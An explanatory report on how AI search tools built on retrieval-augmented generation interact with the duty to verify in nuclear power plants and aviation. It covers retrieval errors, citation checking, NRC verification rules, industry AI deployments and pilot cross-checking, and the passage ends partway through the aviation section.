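# AI search tools and the duty to verify in nuclear power, aviation and medicine

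## What is the duty to verify, and why do AI search tools strain it?

The duty to verify is a professional's obligation to confirm that information is correct before signing or acting on it. The duty can come from law, licence, procedure or ethics. It is part of daily work in nuclear power, aviation and medicine, where a wrong number in a document can lead to a wrecked machine or a patient's death. Nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals are now adopting AI search tools, which find passages in a document collection and use a language model to write an answer from them, usually with citations. The people who use these tools are still responsible for what they sign.

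Suppose an engineer at a nuclear plant is planning the repair of a leaking valve. She asks the plant's AI search tool for the highest torque a mechanic may apply to the nuts that hold the valve's packing in place. Within seconds, the tool produces a fluent paragraph giving the limit as 60 foot-pounds and citing the manufacturer's manual, a plant maintenance procedure and an engineering evaluation from some years ago. She can open all three documents, one or none, and the mechanic will work to whatever number she signs for.

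### Where the duty comes from

In the mid-1980s a group of researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to study organisations that could fail disastrously but had not. Roberts, a member of the group, recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the first three were the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Her colleague Gene Rochlin later listed what sets such organisations apart. They must stay safe to be allowed to operate, while also keeping up their output and service. They cannot easily trade a little safety for a little capacity. They avoid learning by trial and error because their first error may be catastrophic. They run complicated technology in real time, and outsiders notice and criticise any lapse almost at once.

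Roberts concedes that researchers still do not agree on a definition. Most studies also begin with organisations that the researchers already believe to be reliable, so they are better at describing how these organisations operate than at proving which habits keep them safe. The term is even looser when applied to a whole industry. A high-reliability industry is one where errors can kill many people or do lasting damage, and which organises its work to keep errors rare. Much of that work involves people checking one another. The carriers, for instance, used a buddy system in which one crew member watched what another did.

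Part of an engineer's own duty comes from her professional licence, if she has one, though not every plant engineer does. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), tells licensees to keep complete responsibility for their work "regardless of the degree of AI assistance", and to keep records that include the input and output data. The state's rules call this responsibility "responsible charge". According to ethics training material from the state's transportation department, NCDOT (2026), it means that the engineer has full professional knowledge of the work, knows its limits and special requirements, and can answer questions about the decisions in it. An engineer who can only point to the AI tool's paragraph would struggle to answer those questions.

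Regulation also imposes requirements on the plant itself, whoever holds a licence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *10 C.F.R. Appendix B to Part 50*, which sets quality-assurance criteria for US nuclear plants, requires people other than the original designers to verify a design, though the verifiers may work for the same organisation. Another of its 18 criteria is document control, according to an outline from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Plants meet it by keeping controlled documents, which are the approved, current versions of procedures, manuals and drawings, and the only versions staff may use for the work. An AI tool's paragraph, however good, is not a controlled document, because nobody has approved it and the tool may word it differently the next day.

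Professional ethics addresses some of the questions that rules leave open. The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered the case of an engineer who used AI-assisted software to draft design documents and then reviewed them "at a high level". The board welcomes new technology provided that the engineering is still done professionally, so the question is what kind of review counts as professional. Pilots, aircraft mechanics and physicians face the same question under their own licences and rules.

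### Reading, checking and establishing

When the engineer says "I checked it", she may mean only that she read the answer and asked herself whether 60 foot-pounds sounds right for a nut of that size. She would catch 600 this way, but not 60 where the limit is 45, since both are plausible.

She may instead open the cited page and see whether it supports the answer. This takes longer and catches more errors, but she is still starting from the tool's answer and relying on the source it chose. To establish the limit independently, she has to start from the question. She looks up the valve in the plant's document index, finds the limit in the current procedure, and only then compares it with the tool's number. This takes about as much work as having no tool, but it is the only one of these methods that would have given her the right number if the tool had never produced one.

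Independent verification is stricter still, because it requires a second qualified person to reach a conclusion separately from the first. A colleague who looks over the AI answer and agrees with it has not done this. Yet all of these acts can end in the same initials on the same form, so a supervisor cannot tell from the form which one took place.

Software can do part of the checking. *VeriCite* (2025) describes a method that splits an AI answer into separate statements and passes each one, with its cited passages, to another model. That model predicts whether the passages entail the statement, contradict it or do neither, and the software discards any statement they do not entail. This only checks statements against their sources, so a statement that accurately repeats an obsolete page would pass. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) distinguishes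 faithfulness, meaning agreement with the text the model received, from factuality, meaning agreement with the facts. A citation is evidence of faithfulness, but the mechanic needs to know whether the statement is factually correct.

### How an AI search tool produces an answer

Most AI search tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software retrieves passages from the collection and gives them to the language model before the model answers. Diablo Canyon, one of the three original research sites, was also the first US nuclear plant to announce an on-site generative AI system, which uses RAG, according to Nuclear News' *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* (2024). RAG tools have much the same stages. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues built a pipeline of the kind that companies run and traced its errors stage by stage in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of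 Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025).

Before anyone asks a question, the software splits every document into passages called chunks. A chunk can be a paragraph, a section or a fixed length of a few hundred words. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

When the engineer types her question, the embedding model converts that into a vector too, and the software looks for the stored vectors closest to it. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a passage vector p it is

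cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

which comes to 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The software keeps the passages with the highest scores. In many systems a separate model, the reranker, then scores each of these against the question more carefully, and only the top few go forward.

In the last stage, generation, the software joins the question and the surviving passages into one long input, and the language model writes the answer from it. In the design that *VeriCite* describes, an instruction also requires the model to put citations in each statement as it writes. The model therefore generates such a citation just as it generates a number beside it, so the citation is not a record of where the number came from.

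### Where errors enter, and which ones a citation exposes

The first problem is that retrieval can return an outdated document. Suppose the current revision of the plant procedure lowered the torque limit from 60 foot-pounds to 45, and the collection holds both revisions, which are otherwise identical. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a simple example of this problem: when a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", the old and new versions are almost equally similar to any question about it, so the software can't use the similarity score to pick the one in force.

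The ranking can even favour the wrong version. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) asked an ordinary RAG system about a setting in version 2.0 of a programming library. Version 2.0 lacks that setting but later versions have it, so their pages matched the question better and the 2.0 page ranked last of seven. On questions written to test this weakness with amended British laws, ordinary retrieval led to a right answer only about a quarter of the time. Results improved when the software worked out which version the question concerned and searched only that version. A plant could also load only current revisions. But the tool in use at Diablo Canyon is also meant to connect to a station's maintenance history and engineering records (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, 2026), and old values belong in those records.

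If the engineer opens the citation, she finds a real but superseded procedure that gives the same limit as the answer, 60 foot-pounds. She can detect the error only by comparing the procedure's revision number with the plant's index of current revisions. If she doesn't, opening the citation may leave her more confident in the wrong limit.

Retrieval can also miss a passage. For example, the manufacturer might issue a bulletin that lowers the limit for valves with a newer type of packing, but the chunk containing the number might refer only to "this model" without naming it. Leung and colleagues describe a system that failed in this way when asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. It missed the passage with the answer because that passage said "the country" instead of the name. In another case, the software retrieved the right passage, which gave a court's sentence for one of two defendants,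 but the reranker placed it too low to reach the language model. The model then wrongly answered that the other defendant had received the longer sentence.

Checking citations can't reveal a passage that the tool missed. All three of the engineer's citations could be current and accurate while the bulletin sits unread in the same collection. Keyword search misses passages too, including some that search by meaning will find. But a user who gets a finished paragraph instead of a list of forty hits has no obvious sign that there is more to read.

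Errors in generation are easier to catch. The manual might give 60 foot-pounds for dry threads and a lower figure for lubricated ones, because lubricant reduces friction and the same torque stretches the stud further. If the model leaves out the words "for dry threads", the engineer could apply the correct dry-thread figure to a lubricated stud and dangerously overstretch it. Hallucination usually means false or invented content in AI output, but Cossio also counts the omission of crucial details from a source. The engineer will notice the missing condition if she opens the manual and reads the text around the number. She may miss it if the tool shows her only the retrieved chunk, because a value and its condition can be in different chunks.

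An unsupported claim is a statement in an AI answer that the cited source does not back, whether or not the source exists. Her third citation, the old engineering evaluation, might discuss the valve's history of leaks but contain no torque value. Leung and colleagues asked their system which stock exchange a certain retailer traded on, though their documents did not contain the answer. It answered New York because irrelevant passages that mentioned New York had ranked highly. Anyone who opens the cited source and looks for the fact will see that it is missing.

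The right conclusion is less clear, because an unsupported claim can still be true. Language models also draw on what they learned in training. *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents* (2026) reports a test in which 38 of 200 answers were correct even though the retrieved evidence did not fully cover them. The paper recommends that a reviewer who needs an audit-grade trail verify such answers separately. The engineer would therefore have to establish the limit from scratch, after already spending time on a citation that did not support it.

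### Why the tool and the duty pull against each other

Plants buy these tools to save time. At Diablo Canyon the promise was to cut searches "from hours to seconds", as Nuclear News put it. In August 2026 NuScale, a US company that designs small reactors, adopted a rival tool whose seller promised to cut search time by up to 80%, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026). The same month Atomic Canyon, which makes the Diablo Canyon system, offered its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) to plants across the United States and described its goal to World Nuclear News as "less time searching". These figures and slogans come from the sellers.

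US nuclear plants have adopted AI quickly. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* as saying that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had the chance to adopt AI this year, and most did. The magazine adds that humans oversee the tools, which are kept well away from plant operations. That is reassuring only to the extent that the humans check the output. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a presentation on NIVA's trial to an NRC symposium, carried a warning on its first slide that every screenshot showed "UNVERIFIED OUTPUT", an accurate label that leaves verification to whoever is looking at the screen.

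AI search tools make checking a separate task from finding. Before these tools, the engineer had to open the document to learn the torque limit, so by the time she had the number she had also seen the title page, the revision, the table heading and the note about dry threads. She did most of the checking while finding the number and didn't need to set aside time for it. With an AI search tool, she gets the number first. Opening the document then takes extra time and usually only confirms what is on her screen, so it is the easiest part of the work to skip when she is busy.

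An answer drawn from several documents also takes more work to check than a single passage. If it has three citations, she has three pages to read and three revisions to look up instead of one of each. She must also make sure that the documents concern the same valve in the same configuration, because a model can join facts that do not belong together. Leung and colleagues record an answer that merged two defendants' cases. Sometimes only a combination of sources supports a sentence, so she has to hold several pages in mind and redo the inference herself. The more the tool has condensed, the more of the reading it saved her she must do anyway to check the answer properly.

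If the tool finds the right procedure in seconds and she then reads the procedure, she still saves the search time without skipping the check. She saves the most time when she reads only the tool's paragraph and signs, which is what the duty to verify exists to prevent.

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for evidence. An engineer who accepts a tool's answer of 60 foot-pounds without checking, because the tool was right all last month, shows this bias even if the answer is correct.

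An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, an engineer never learns of a manufacturer's bulletin because the tool's answer doesn't mention it.

A person makes a commission error when they follow a tool's wrong advice despite having contrary evidence available. For example, they might sign for a value of 60 while the current procedure, which sets a limit of 45, is open in another window.

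A second person does not automatically fix any of this, because the second check can fail for the same reason as the first. Dependence is the degree to which one failure, such as a tool's error, makes the next failure, such as a checker's miss, more likely. If her colleague reads the AI answer before looking for the limit, or asks the same tool the same question, he is likely to miss the same bulletin she did, and their two signatures on the form will not represent independent checks.

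In aviation, tool qualification is the formal process for showing that people can rely on a software tool without verifying its output. The engineer's search tool has not been through this process, so she still has to open three documents and consult an index of current revisions.

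## How do nuclear plants check work, and where do AI search tools fit in?

Once the mechanic has repaired the leaking valve, operators have to put it back into service. Suppose it is part of the auxiliary feedwater system, which pumps water to the steam generators when the normal supply fails so they can keep removing heat from the reactor. Before the repair, an operator shut the isolation valves on either side of the leak and hung warning tags on them. Someone now has to open both. The operators work from a line-up sheet, which lists every valve in the system and its required position.

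If one of the two valves stays shut, the plant still runs normally because it doesn't need auxiliary feedwater on an ordinary day. The mistake stays hidden until the plant needs that water. According to the NRC, closed valves in this kind of system contributed to the start of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. Much of how US plants now check valves comes from the rules that followed.

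### Four ways to check a valve

The operator who reopens the valves first checks his own work, using a routine plants teach called STAR, for stop, think, act and review. He stops at the valve and compares the number on its label with the number on his sheet. He thinks about what should happen when he turns the handwheel, turns it, and looks to see whether it happened. This takes a few seconds, and he is supposed to do it at every valve he touches. Plants teach self-checking because people who have done a job a hundred times stop looking at what their hands are doing, and the valves on the next pump look just like these. It does little to catch mistakes of understanding, such as an operator's wrong belief that a valve should be shut.

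When a step worries an operator, he can ask a colleague to watch. In peer checking, the two agree on what the operator is about to do, and the colleague speaks up if he starts to do something else. Peer checking is usually informal, and it can stop a mistake before it has any effect. Its weakness is that the colleague has already heard the operator's plan and is likely to look at a valve with that plan in mind.

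Concurrent verification is more formal. Two qualified people stand at the valve together, and before either touches it, each confirms from the label and the procedure that it is the right one. Then one acts while the other watches. DOE (1993), a guide for US Department of Energy sites, describes a verifier who "independently observes and/or confirms" the operation. Plants require this method when a mistake would do immediate harm, such as tripping the reactor, or when nobody could undo it. They also use it for settings that are hard to check later. To confirm that a valve is three turns open, for example, a later checker would have to close it and count the turns, which would disturb the setting.

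Leaving an isolation valve shut does no immediate harm, so the plant can use independent verification. The first operator opens both valves, signs the sheet and leaves. Later, a second qualified operator goes out alone with the procedure, finds each valve and checks its position, for instance by turning the handwheel slightly towards closed and feeling it move. If they went together, the first operator could lead the second to the wrong valve, and both would sign for it.

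The NRC required this second check in its November 1980 plan for improving plant safety after Three Mile Island. It applies when operators take safety equipment out of service for maintenance, testing or calibration, and again when they return it to service. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 84-51* (1984) explains that operators must independently verify a safety component whenever they change its alignment while the plant needs the system. After a maintenance outage, they must also verify all safety line-ups before the plant enters a mode that needs them. Both people sign or initial the check. One of them may use a control-room indicator instead of walking to the valve, if the indicator positively shows the valve's position and that person looks at it personally.

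A test can sometimes replace the second person's check, but only if it covers everything the work affected. Operators often test a pump by running it on recirculation, which sends the water in a loop back to its source. The pump could pass that test while a shut valve further along blocked the flow to the steam generator.

Some people objected that independent verification took too long and implied a lack of confidence in operators. The NRC called this short-sighted, because "even the best operators will make an occasional error". One of its many examples came from Turkey Point in Florida, where in April 1983 an operator went to check that valves in some new steam lines were shut and to hang tags on them. Five days later he realised that his tags were on the older lines, whose closed valves had cut off the steam to two auxiliary feedwater pumps. The third pump was already out for maintenance,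 so the reactor was running at full power with none of the three available.

A signature, such as an engineer's initials beside a torque limit, doesn't prove that anyone checked. At Rancho Seco in California in 1982, a high-pressure injection pump was out of action for 66 hours and a diesel generator for 29 without the control-room operators knowing. Other operators had been filling in the log sheet for both machines without making sure the entries were accurate. NRC inspectors also found plants that had no adequate definition of "independent verification", or whose procedures didn't make clear what a person had to do before signing.

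### When the paper is wrong

All four methods compare the valve with the line-up sheet. If the sheet wrongly lists the downstream valve as shut, the first operator will carefully shut it and the second will confirm that it is shut. Both will sign honestly, and the error will remain because neither operator's job was to check the sheet itself.

The NRC's examples also include this kind of failure. Oyster Creek, in New Jersey, ran for over 21 months with a valve that mechanics had assembled incorrectly. The maintenance procedure was inadequate, and so was the test procedure that should have exposed the mistake. At Arkansas Nuclear One, three quarterly battery tests in a row gave results outside the limits, and nobody corrected the problem. The test procedure contained the limits but didn't identify them as the criteria for passing.

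AI search tools mostly affect the written work at a nuclear plant. Engineers use them to find the numbers and past experience that go into procedures, calculations and reports. The relevant checks are therefore those for documents. In the United States, most of these come from Appendix B, the NRC's quality-assurance criteria.

#### Design verification

Suppose an engineer is planning a change to the feedwater line. She asks a search tool for the minimum flow that the steam generator needs and uses the answer in a calculation. Under Appendix B, someone else has to verify her design. The plant can choose how, for example by reviewing the design, repeating the calculation with an alternative or simplified method, or testing the result.

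A colleague who reviews an engineer's calculation may check all the arithmetic and still accept a flow figure because it has a citation. Appendix B requires the reviewer to be someone other than the original designer. If he looks up the figure with the same search tool the engineer used, he still meets that requirement as written, but his check is hardly independent of hers. A second AI model can't take his place because Appendix B gives the task to "individuals or groups", though he may use one to help.

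Nuclear plants also use a quality standard called NQA-1, which NRC rules accept where Appendix B supplements it as necessary. EFCOG's *SW Audit Checklist* (2020), from a group of US Department of Energy contractors, reproduces what such a standard requires of computer programs used in design. Someone must either verify beforehand that the program produces correct solutions or verify its results with the design analysis each time. Engineers can do the first for a program that calculates flow through pipes, because they can test it over a known range of inputs and then keep it unchanged. It is hard to see how they could do this for a language model that takes any question and searches a growing collection, so they would have to verify each result. A number that an engineer looks up affects the design in the same way wherever it came from, though one could argue that the standard was not meant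 to cover looking up numbers.

#### Document control

The document-control criterion in Appendix B requires authorised people to review procedures, instructions and drawings, including any changes to them, for adequacy and approve them before release. The plant must also make sure that the approved documents reach the place where the work happens and that people there use them. An operator therefore may not line up valves by following an AI tool's answer.

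An AI tool may still help to write the line-up sheet. Once the right people have reviewed and approved the sheet, it is a controlled document like any other. Appendix B does not require anyone to record that a model wrote the first draft. Without that record, a reviewer might reasonably assume that a colleague traced the pipe on the drawing and considered each valve in turn, and so concentrate on the steps that look unusual, when perhaps nobody has traced the pipe. A plant could deal with this by marking machine-written drafts and requiring the person who submits one to trace the pipe on the drawing first.

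#### Information for the regulator

Under another NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.9, information that a plant gives to the NRC, or that the NRC requires it to keep, must be complete and accurate in all material respects. The rule has no exception for mistakes that began in software, and the plant that holds the licence is responsible regardless of who sold it the tool.

Completeness is the harder requirement for an AI search tool to meet. A report to the NRC about the leaking feedwater valve might describe four earlier leaks at the plant, with a maintenance record cited for each, but omit a fifth because the mechanic wrote "weeping at the gland" instead of "leak" and the search missed it. Opening the four citations would not reveal the omission, which is material if the fifth leak would have changed the NRC's view of the valve. The same rule requires a plant to notify the NRC within two working days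 of identifying information with significant implications for public health and safety, which could include a serious error in an earlier submission.

Some companies want language models to write much of this material. In a 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, Guerra and Khlaaf criticise the use of language models to generate licensing documents in the hope of getting plants approved faster. The practice has some merit, since licensing documents repeat a lot of standard text and people review them before they go out. But writing a safety analysis is also one way engineers discover that the analysis is wrong. An engineer who has to explain in her own words why a pump will still deliver enough water with one valve failed may notice that it won't. If a model writes the explanation, she needs to do that reasoning separately.

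The same concern applies to decisions that never reach the NRC as applications. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a plant determines for itself whether it may make a change without asking the NRC first. The NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a September 2025 talk by Nuclearn, which sells AI software to nuclear plants, on how AI is transforming this work. If the plant gets the answer wrong, it could make the change before the NRC has seen it.

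### From one plant to the whole fleet

Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), which runs Diablo Canyon, announced in November 2024 that it would install Neutron Enterprise, Atomic Canyon's AI search system. Maureen Zawalick, a vice president at PG&E, estimated in The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* that the plant's staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching through databases, records and procedures, roughly the working time of seven or eight full-time employees. She told Utility Dive that a single operational problem could take "hours or days of work" just to find the relevant records and move the data into a spreadsheet. She said PG&E would have no hard figures on the time saved until the tool had been in use for a while.

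The system's first users could search only public regulatory documents, and PG&E planned to add the plant's own instructions and reports in the third quarter of 2025. The software runs on eight Nvidia processors at the plant, without cloud access, so that sensitive documents stay on site. Zawalick told The Markup that it was a "copilot" and said it was not a "decision-maker".

Trey Lauderdale, who runs Atomic Canyon, argues that using AI to search documents carries little risk, because a worker whose search fails can go back to the old way of looking. That helps only when the worker can tell that the search has failed. A wrong summary also leaves the correct instructions in the original document unchanged, which protects people who go on to read it.

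Diablo Canyon's state-appointed safety committee first heard about the deal from the news. After two fact-finding visits, it called the plant's use of AI "positive" and said it had no safety concerns. Tamara Kneese of Data & Society, a non-profit research group, accepted that AI could make a narrow search service more efficient but doubted that PG&E would limit its use of AI to that.

The wider industry was soon working on a shared version, NIVA. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island to raise standards at its plants, sponsors the project. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research organisation, manages it. Atomic Canyon won a competition to build it, Lauderdale told Axios in *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*. Austin, who presented the project for EPRI, said work on the first version of the portal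 took place in the third quarter of 2025. Plants were already trying the tool by March 2026, when he labelled all his screenshots as unverified output.

The trial lasted six months. Early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors and generates about a third of US nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The fleetwide launch in August 2026 covered commercial plants that belong to the industry groups behind the tool.

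NIVA searches documents that the industry shares, such as NRC guides, INPO standards and EPRI technical reports, while Neutron connects to the records of a single plant. An engineer who wants to know whether other plants have had trouble with her type of feedwater valve could ask NIVA. To check the valve's correct position in her own plant, she needs the plant's line-up procedure, which a tool like Neutron can help her find. Atomic Canyon hopes that plants will eventually buy both. Lauderdale told Axios that the industry can't grow as planned without AI because it doesn't have enough engineers and other technical staff. That shortage also leaves fewer experienced people to notice when an AI tool gives a wrong answer.

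Nuclearn is the main competitor to appear in *IEEE Spectrum*'s article on the subject this autumn. Slashdot quotes the magazine as saying that Nuclearn reports more than 65 US partners. Many of these are traditional plants, but the total also includes the reactor designer NuScale. The magazine describes paperwork as a nuclear plant's main product apart from electricity, since staff document every problem from a cracked pavement to a reactor fault. Nuclearn's software helps them file that paperwork faster and find out how someone solved a similar problem before.

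Plants have had little independent information for comparing these products. In 2025 Atomic Canyon began working with Idaho National Laboratory on benchmarks for nuclear AI, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks*. A benchmark would let a plant put the same questions to each tool and count the errors. Atomic Canyon told Utility Dive that its models are 40% more accurate than existing solutions. Until plants have benchmark results, a claim like this is of limited use to a buyer who doesn't know which solutions or questions the company had in mind.

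### Is a troubleshooting plan still search?

Austin lists three uses for NIVA, each led by a different organisation. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, leads knowledge transfer, which means helping staff learn about a subject. A new engineer might ask how auxiliary feedwater systems work and which NRC guides apply to them. She can check the explanation against the guides, and because she is learning rather than preparing a job, she has some time to notice a mistake before any work depends on it.

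INPO leads the search of operating experience, meaning reports of what has gone wrong at other plants. Searching by meaning probably has its clearest advantage over keywords here, since different plants may describe the same fault in different words. An engineer can easily confirm that a report exists and concerns the same kind of valve, but she can't so easily confirm that there are no others. A plant that takes "no similar events found" as a fact about the industry would therefore be relying on the tool much more heavily.

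EPRI leads work on the third use, troubleshooting. Austin describes the aim as "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions". Nuclear Engineering International expects the finished module to guide staff through a problem step by step and suggest what may have failed. Every suggestion will carry citations so that engineers can "instantly verify" it against plant records before they act.

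If an engineer's auxiliary feedwater pump is delivering too little water, an AI search tool might suggest first checking for a worn impeller, the rotating part that pushes the water. It might cite the manufacturer's manual, which explains that a worn impeller reduces flow, and a report from another plant where this happened. The engineer can verify that both citations are correct, but a partly closed valve would also reduce the flow, and a faulty meter could make normal flow look low. No document in the tool's collection can establish why this pump is short of water today, so she has to check the valve, compare the meter with another instrument and perhaps open the pump.

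Writing a troubleshooting plan therefore takes more than search. The tool retrieves facts about pumps in general and then draws a conclusion about a particular pump, and its citations support only the general facts. The plan also tells people what to do, such as shut a valve and watch the pressure. Before anyone shuts the valve, someone has to check whether the plant can do without that line for the next ten minutes, and the operators need an approved procedure.

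The module can still be useful. Engineers have always diagnosed faults by remembering similar ones, and a tool with access to reports from the whole fleet may suggest a cause that nobody in the room would have thought of. If engineers treat its suggestions as possibilities to test, their measurements will show which ones are wrong. The risk is greater when the test is slow or expensive and the first suggestion sounds convincing, because they may then skip the test and replace the impeller when the real cause is the partly closed valve.

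Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes a system Argonne National Laboratory has tried, in which diagnostic software identifies a fault from the plant's data and physics-based models, and a language model explains the diagnosis to operators. If the fault is in a pump, for example, engineers can check the diagnosis against the pump's readings and the equations that govern it. The language model could still explain a correct diagnosis badly, but it doesn't have to produce the diagnosis from documents.

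*Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations* (Oxford, 2025) reports Nuclearn's claim that its Gamma2 model solved a long-standing problem with an auxiliary feedwater pump at a nuclear plant in Texas. To verify this, we would need to know whether the pump ran properly after the repair and what the engineers had already ruled out.

NIVA's troubleshooting module is behind its original schedule. It was planned for the second quarter of 2026 in EPRI's slides, but when the other two parts launched in August, Atomic Canyon was still promising a restricted pilot later in the year. That pilot will matter for *IEEE Spectrum*'s October claim that these language models go nowhere near plant operations. An assistant that finds a report fits that description well, but one that takes operators through a fault in a safety system would be much closer to plant operations.

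### What regulators have said

Nuclear regulators have mostly concluded that their existing rules are adequate for AI, though they acknowledge that the details need work. In September 2024 the regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The paper offers principles for using AI safely and securely at nuclear facilities and encourages its beneficial uses, but does not create new legal requirements.

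The NRC began reviewing its own rules in June 2023, and the results came out in October 2024. The review covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways of meeting those regulations. According to the NRC's summary, the framework is generally sufficient, but clearer guidance may help in some areas. The review identified potential gaps in 71 guides, roughly one in seven.

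Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, sorts the gaps into eight categories. One is "implied manual actions", which covers guides written on the assumption that a person will do a task that a plant might now give to an AI system. Others include special computations, software for critical applications, periodic testing, and training and human factors. A search tool that helps an engineer write a procedure doesn't fit neatly into any of them. The review focused mainly on where AI might replace a calculation or a human action, whereas a search tool changes what a person knows when performing the action.

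The NRC's working group considered nine ways of filling the gaps. It preferred various forms of staff guidance, including a single regulatory guide for all uses of AI. It least favoured revising the old guides one at a time, relying on standards from professional bodies, writing new regulations and doing nothing. Dennis acknowledged that without guidance, applicants and NRC reviewers would find it hard to tell whether an application was complete.

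The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published advice in *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025). The publication is part of the agency's Nuclear Energy Series, which gives technical guidance and is separate from the IAEA's safety standards.

Plants that adopted NIVA in August 2026 were therefore still working largely under rules written for people and older software. Those rules apply regardless of how someone drafted a document, but they leave open how thoroughly an engineer must check an AI answer before using it and whether a colleague may use the same tool to verify her work. Each plant has to decide both questions itself and be ready to defend its decisions to an inspector.

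On a page last updated on 5 November 2026, the NRC uses "super intelligence", or "SI", for what it used to call artificial intelligence, though earlier documents keep the old name in their titles. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to adopt the new term without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). For the NRC, the term covers ordinary machine learning and document search, and it doesn't mean that nuclear plants are using machines that are cleverer than people.

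The NRC had scheduled its seventh public workshop on AI for 15 September, two weeks before that order, and planned to report on its regulatory work and demonstrate how its own staff use the technology. The agency has been fairly cautious in using AI. Its first generative AI system, a chatbot called SimplifAI, went into use in August 2025 and answers staff questions from NRC documents, using an OpenAI model. The chatbot was one of only four entries in the agency's 2025 AI inventory, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). The NRC's chief data officer, Basia Sall, said that each entry combined several uses and that most were still pilots.

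The NRC may also use AI to review what plants submit. At the September 2025 workshop, an NRC staff member spoke about using AI to review power uprates, which are requests to raise a reactor's licensed output. A plant engineer might use an AI search tool to prepare such a request, and the NRC reviewer might use another to examine it. Both tools would search many of the same NRC documents, so the reviewer could miss the same page the engineer missed.

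## How do pilots and aircraft mechanics cross-check, and what may an AI manual search do?

A second operator at a nuclear plant can check a valve hours after the first one opened it. Airline pilots often have to catch an error within seconds, so two pilots check each other as they fly. Aircraft mechanics work more like the nuclear operators, following a controlled document and, for the most critical jobs, having another person inspect the result. The AI search tools discussed here are for the mechanics.

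### Two pilots, two jobs

At any moment, one pilot, the "pilot flying", controls the aircraft's path while the other, the "pilot monitoring", watches it. The captain can be either. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes these roles in its guidance to airlines, *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017). The pilot flying keeps that role even when the autopilot is on, and shouldn't take on distracting tasks. If such a task is unavoidable, the pilot flying hands over control aloud and the other pilot accepts it aloud.

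The pilot monitoring reports problems through callouts, which are short set phrases. If the aircraft drifts above its proper path to the runway while the captain is flying, the junior pilot monitoring him might call "one dot high", referring to the marks on an instrument. He answers "correcting" and brings the aircraft back down. If he does nothing after two calls, she can say "I have control, going around", take over and climb away. He may be ill or fixated on something else, and there is no time to find out which. The airline sets the words and conditions in advance, so she doesn't have to decide on the spot whether she may take control.

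Checklists work similarly. The FAA discourages the answers "set" and "checked", and prefers pilots to read out the actual switch position or displayed value. It is harder to read out a number without looking than to say "checked", which a pilot can do from habit, much as the operators at Rancho Seco filled in log sheets for machines that were out of action.

Monitoring still fails fairly often. According to the FAA, time pressure can lead to "looking without seeing", and pilots often don't notice that their own monitoring has slipped. Quiet periods are also difficult, because people struggle to keep watching for errors that almost never happen. Sometimes the airline's own procedures distract pilots. One airline dropped a required passenger announcement as the aircraft passed 10,000 feet, which had taken one pilot's attention away just when new altitude instructions were likely.

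### Checking an entry before it takes effect

Pilots type their route, weights and speeds into a flight management computer, and the autopilot can then follow the route. When one pilot enters a change, the other compares it with the chart or the controller's instruction before either of them executes it. Both then watch what the aircraft does. Some airlines teach this as "Confirm, Activate, Monitor, Intervene". They confirm first because some entries don't take effect until minutes later, when the pilots may be busy with something else.

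A crash in Colombia shows why the order matters. On 20 December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali accepted an offer to land on a different runway to save time. One pilot wanted to fly directly to a radio beacon called Rozo, labelled "R" on the approach chart. He entered "R" and executed it, but in the computer that letter brought up Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards Bogotá, and when the crew turned back to line up with the runway, they hit a mountain.

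In its *Cali Accident Report*, Aeronautica Civil, Colombia's aviation authority, found that the pilot did not verify the selection or get the other pilot's approval, although the airline's procedures required both. Looking at the proposed route on the map would probably have been enough to verify it. But Aeronautica Civil also found that the crew had left themselves too little time to prepare for the approach and should have abandoned it. The chart and the computer showed the same navigation data differently, although one supplier had provided both. When the pilot chose the direct route, the computer also removed the points in between from the display, which made it harder for the crew to work out where they were.

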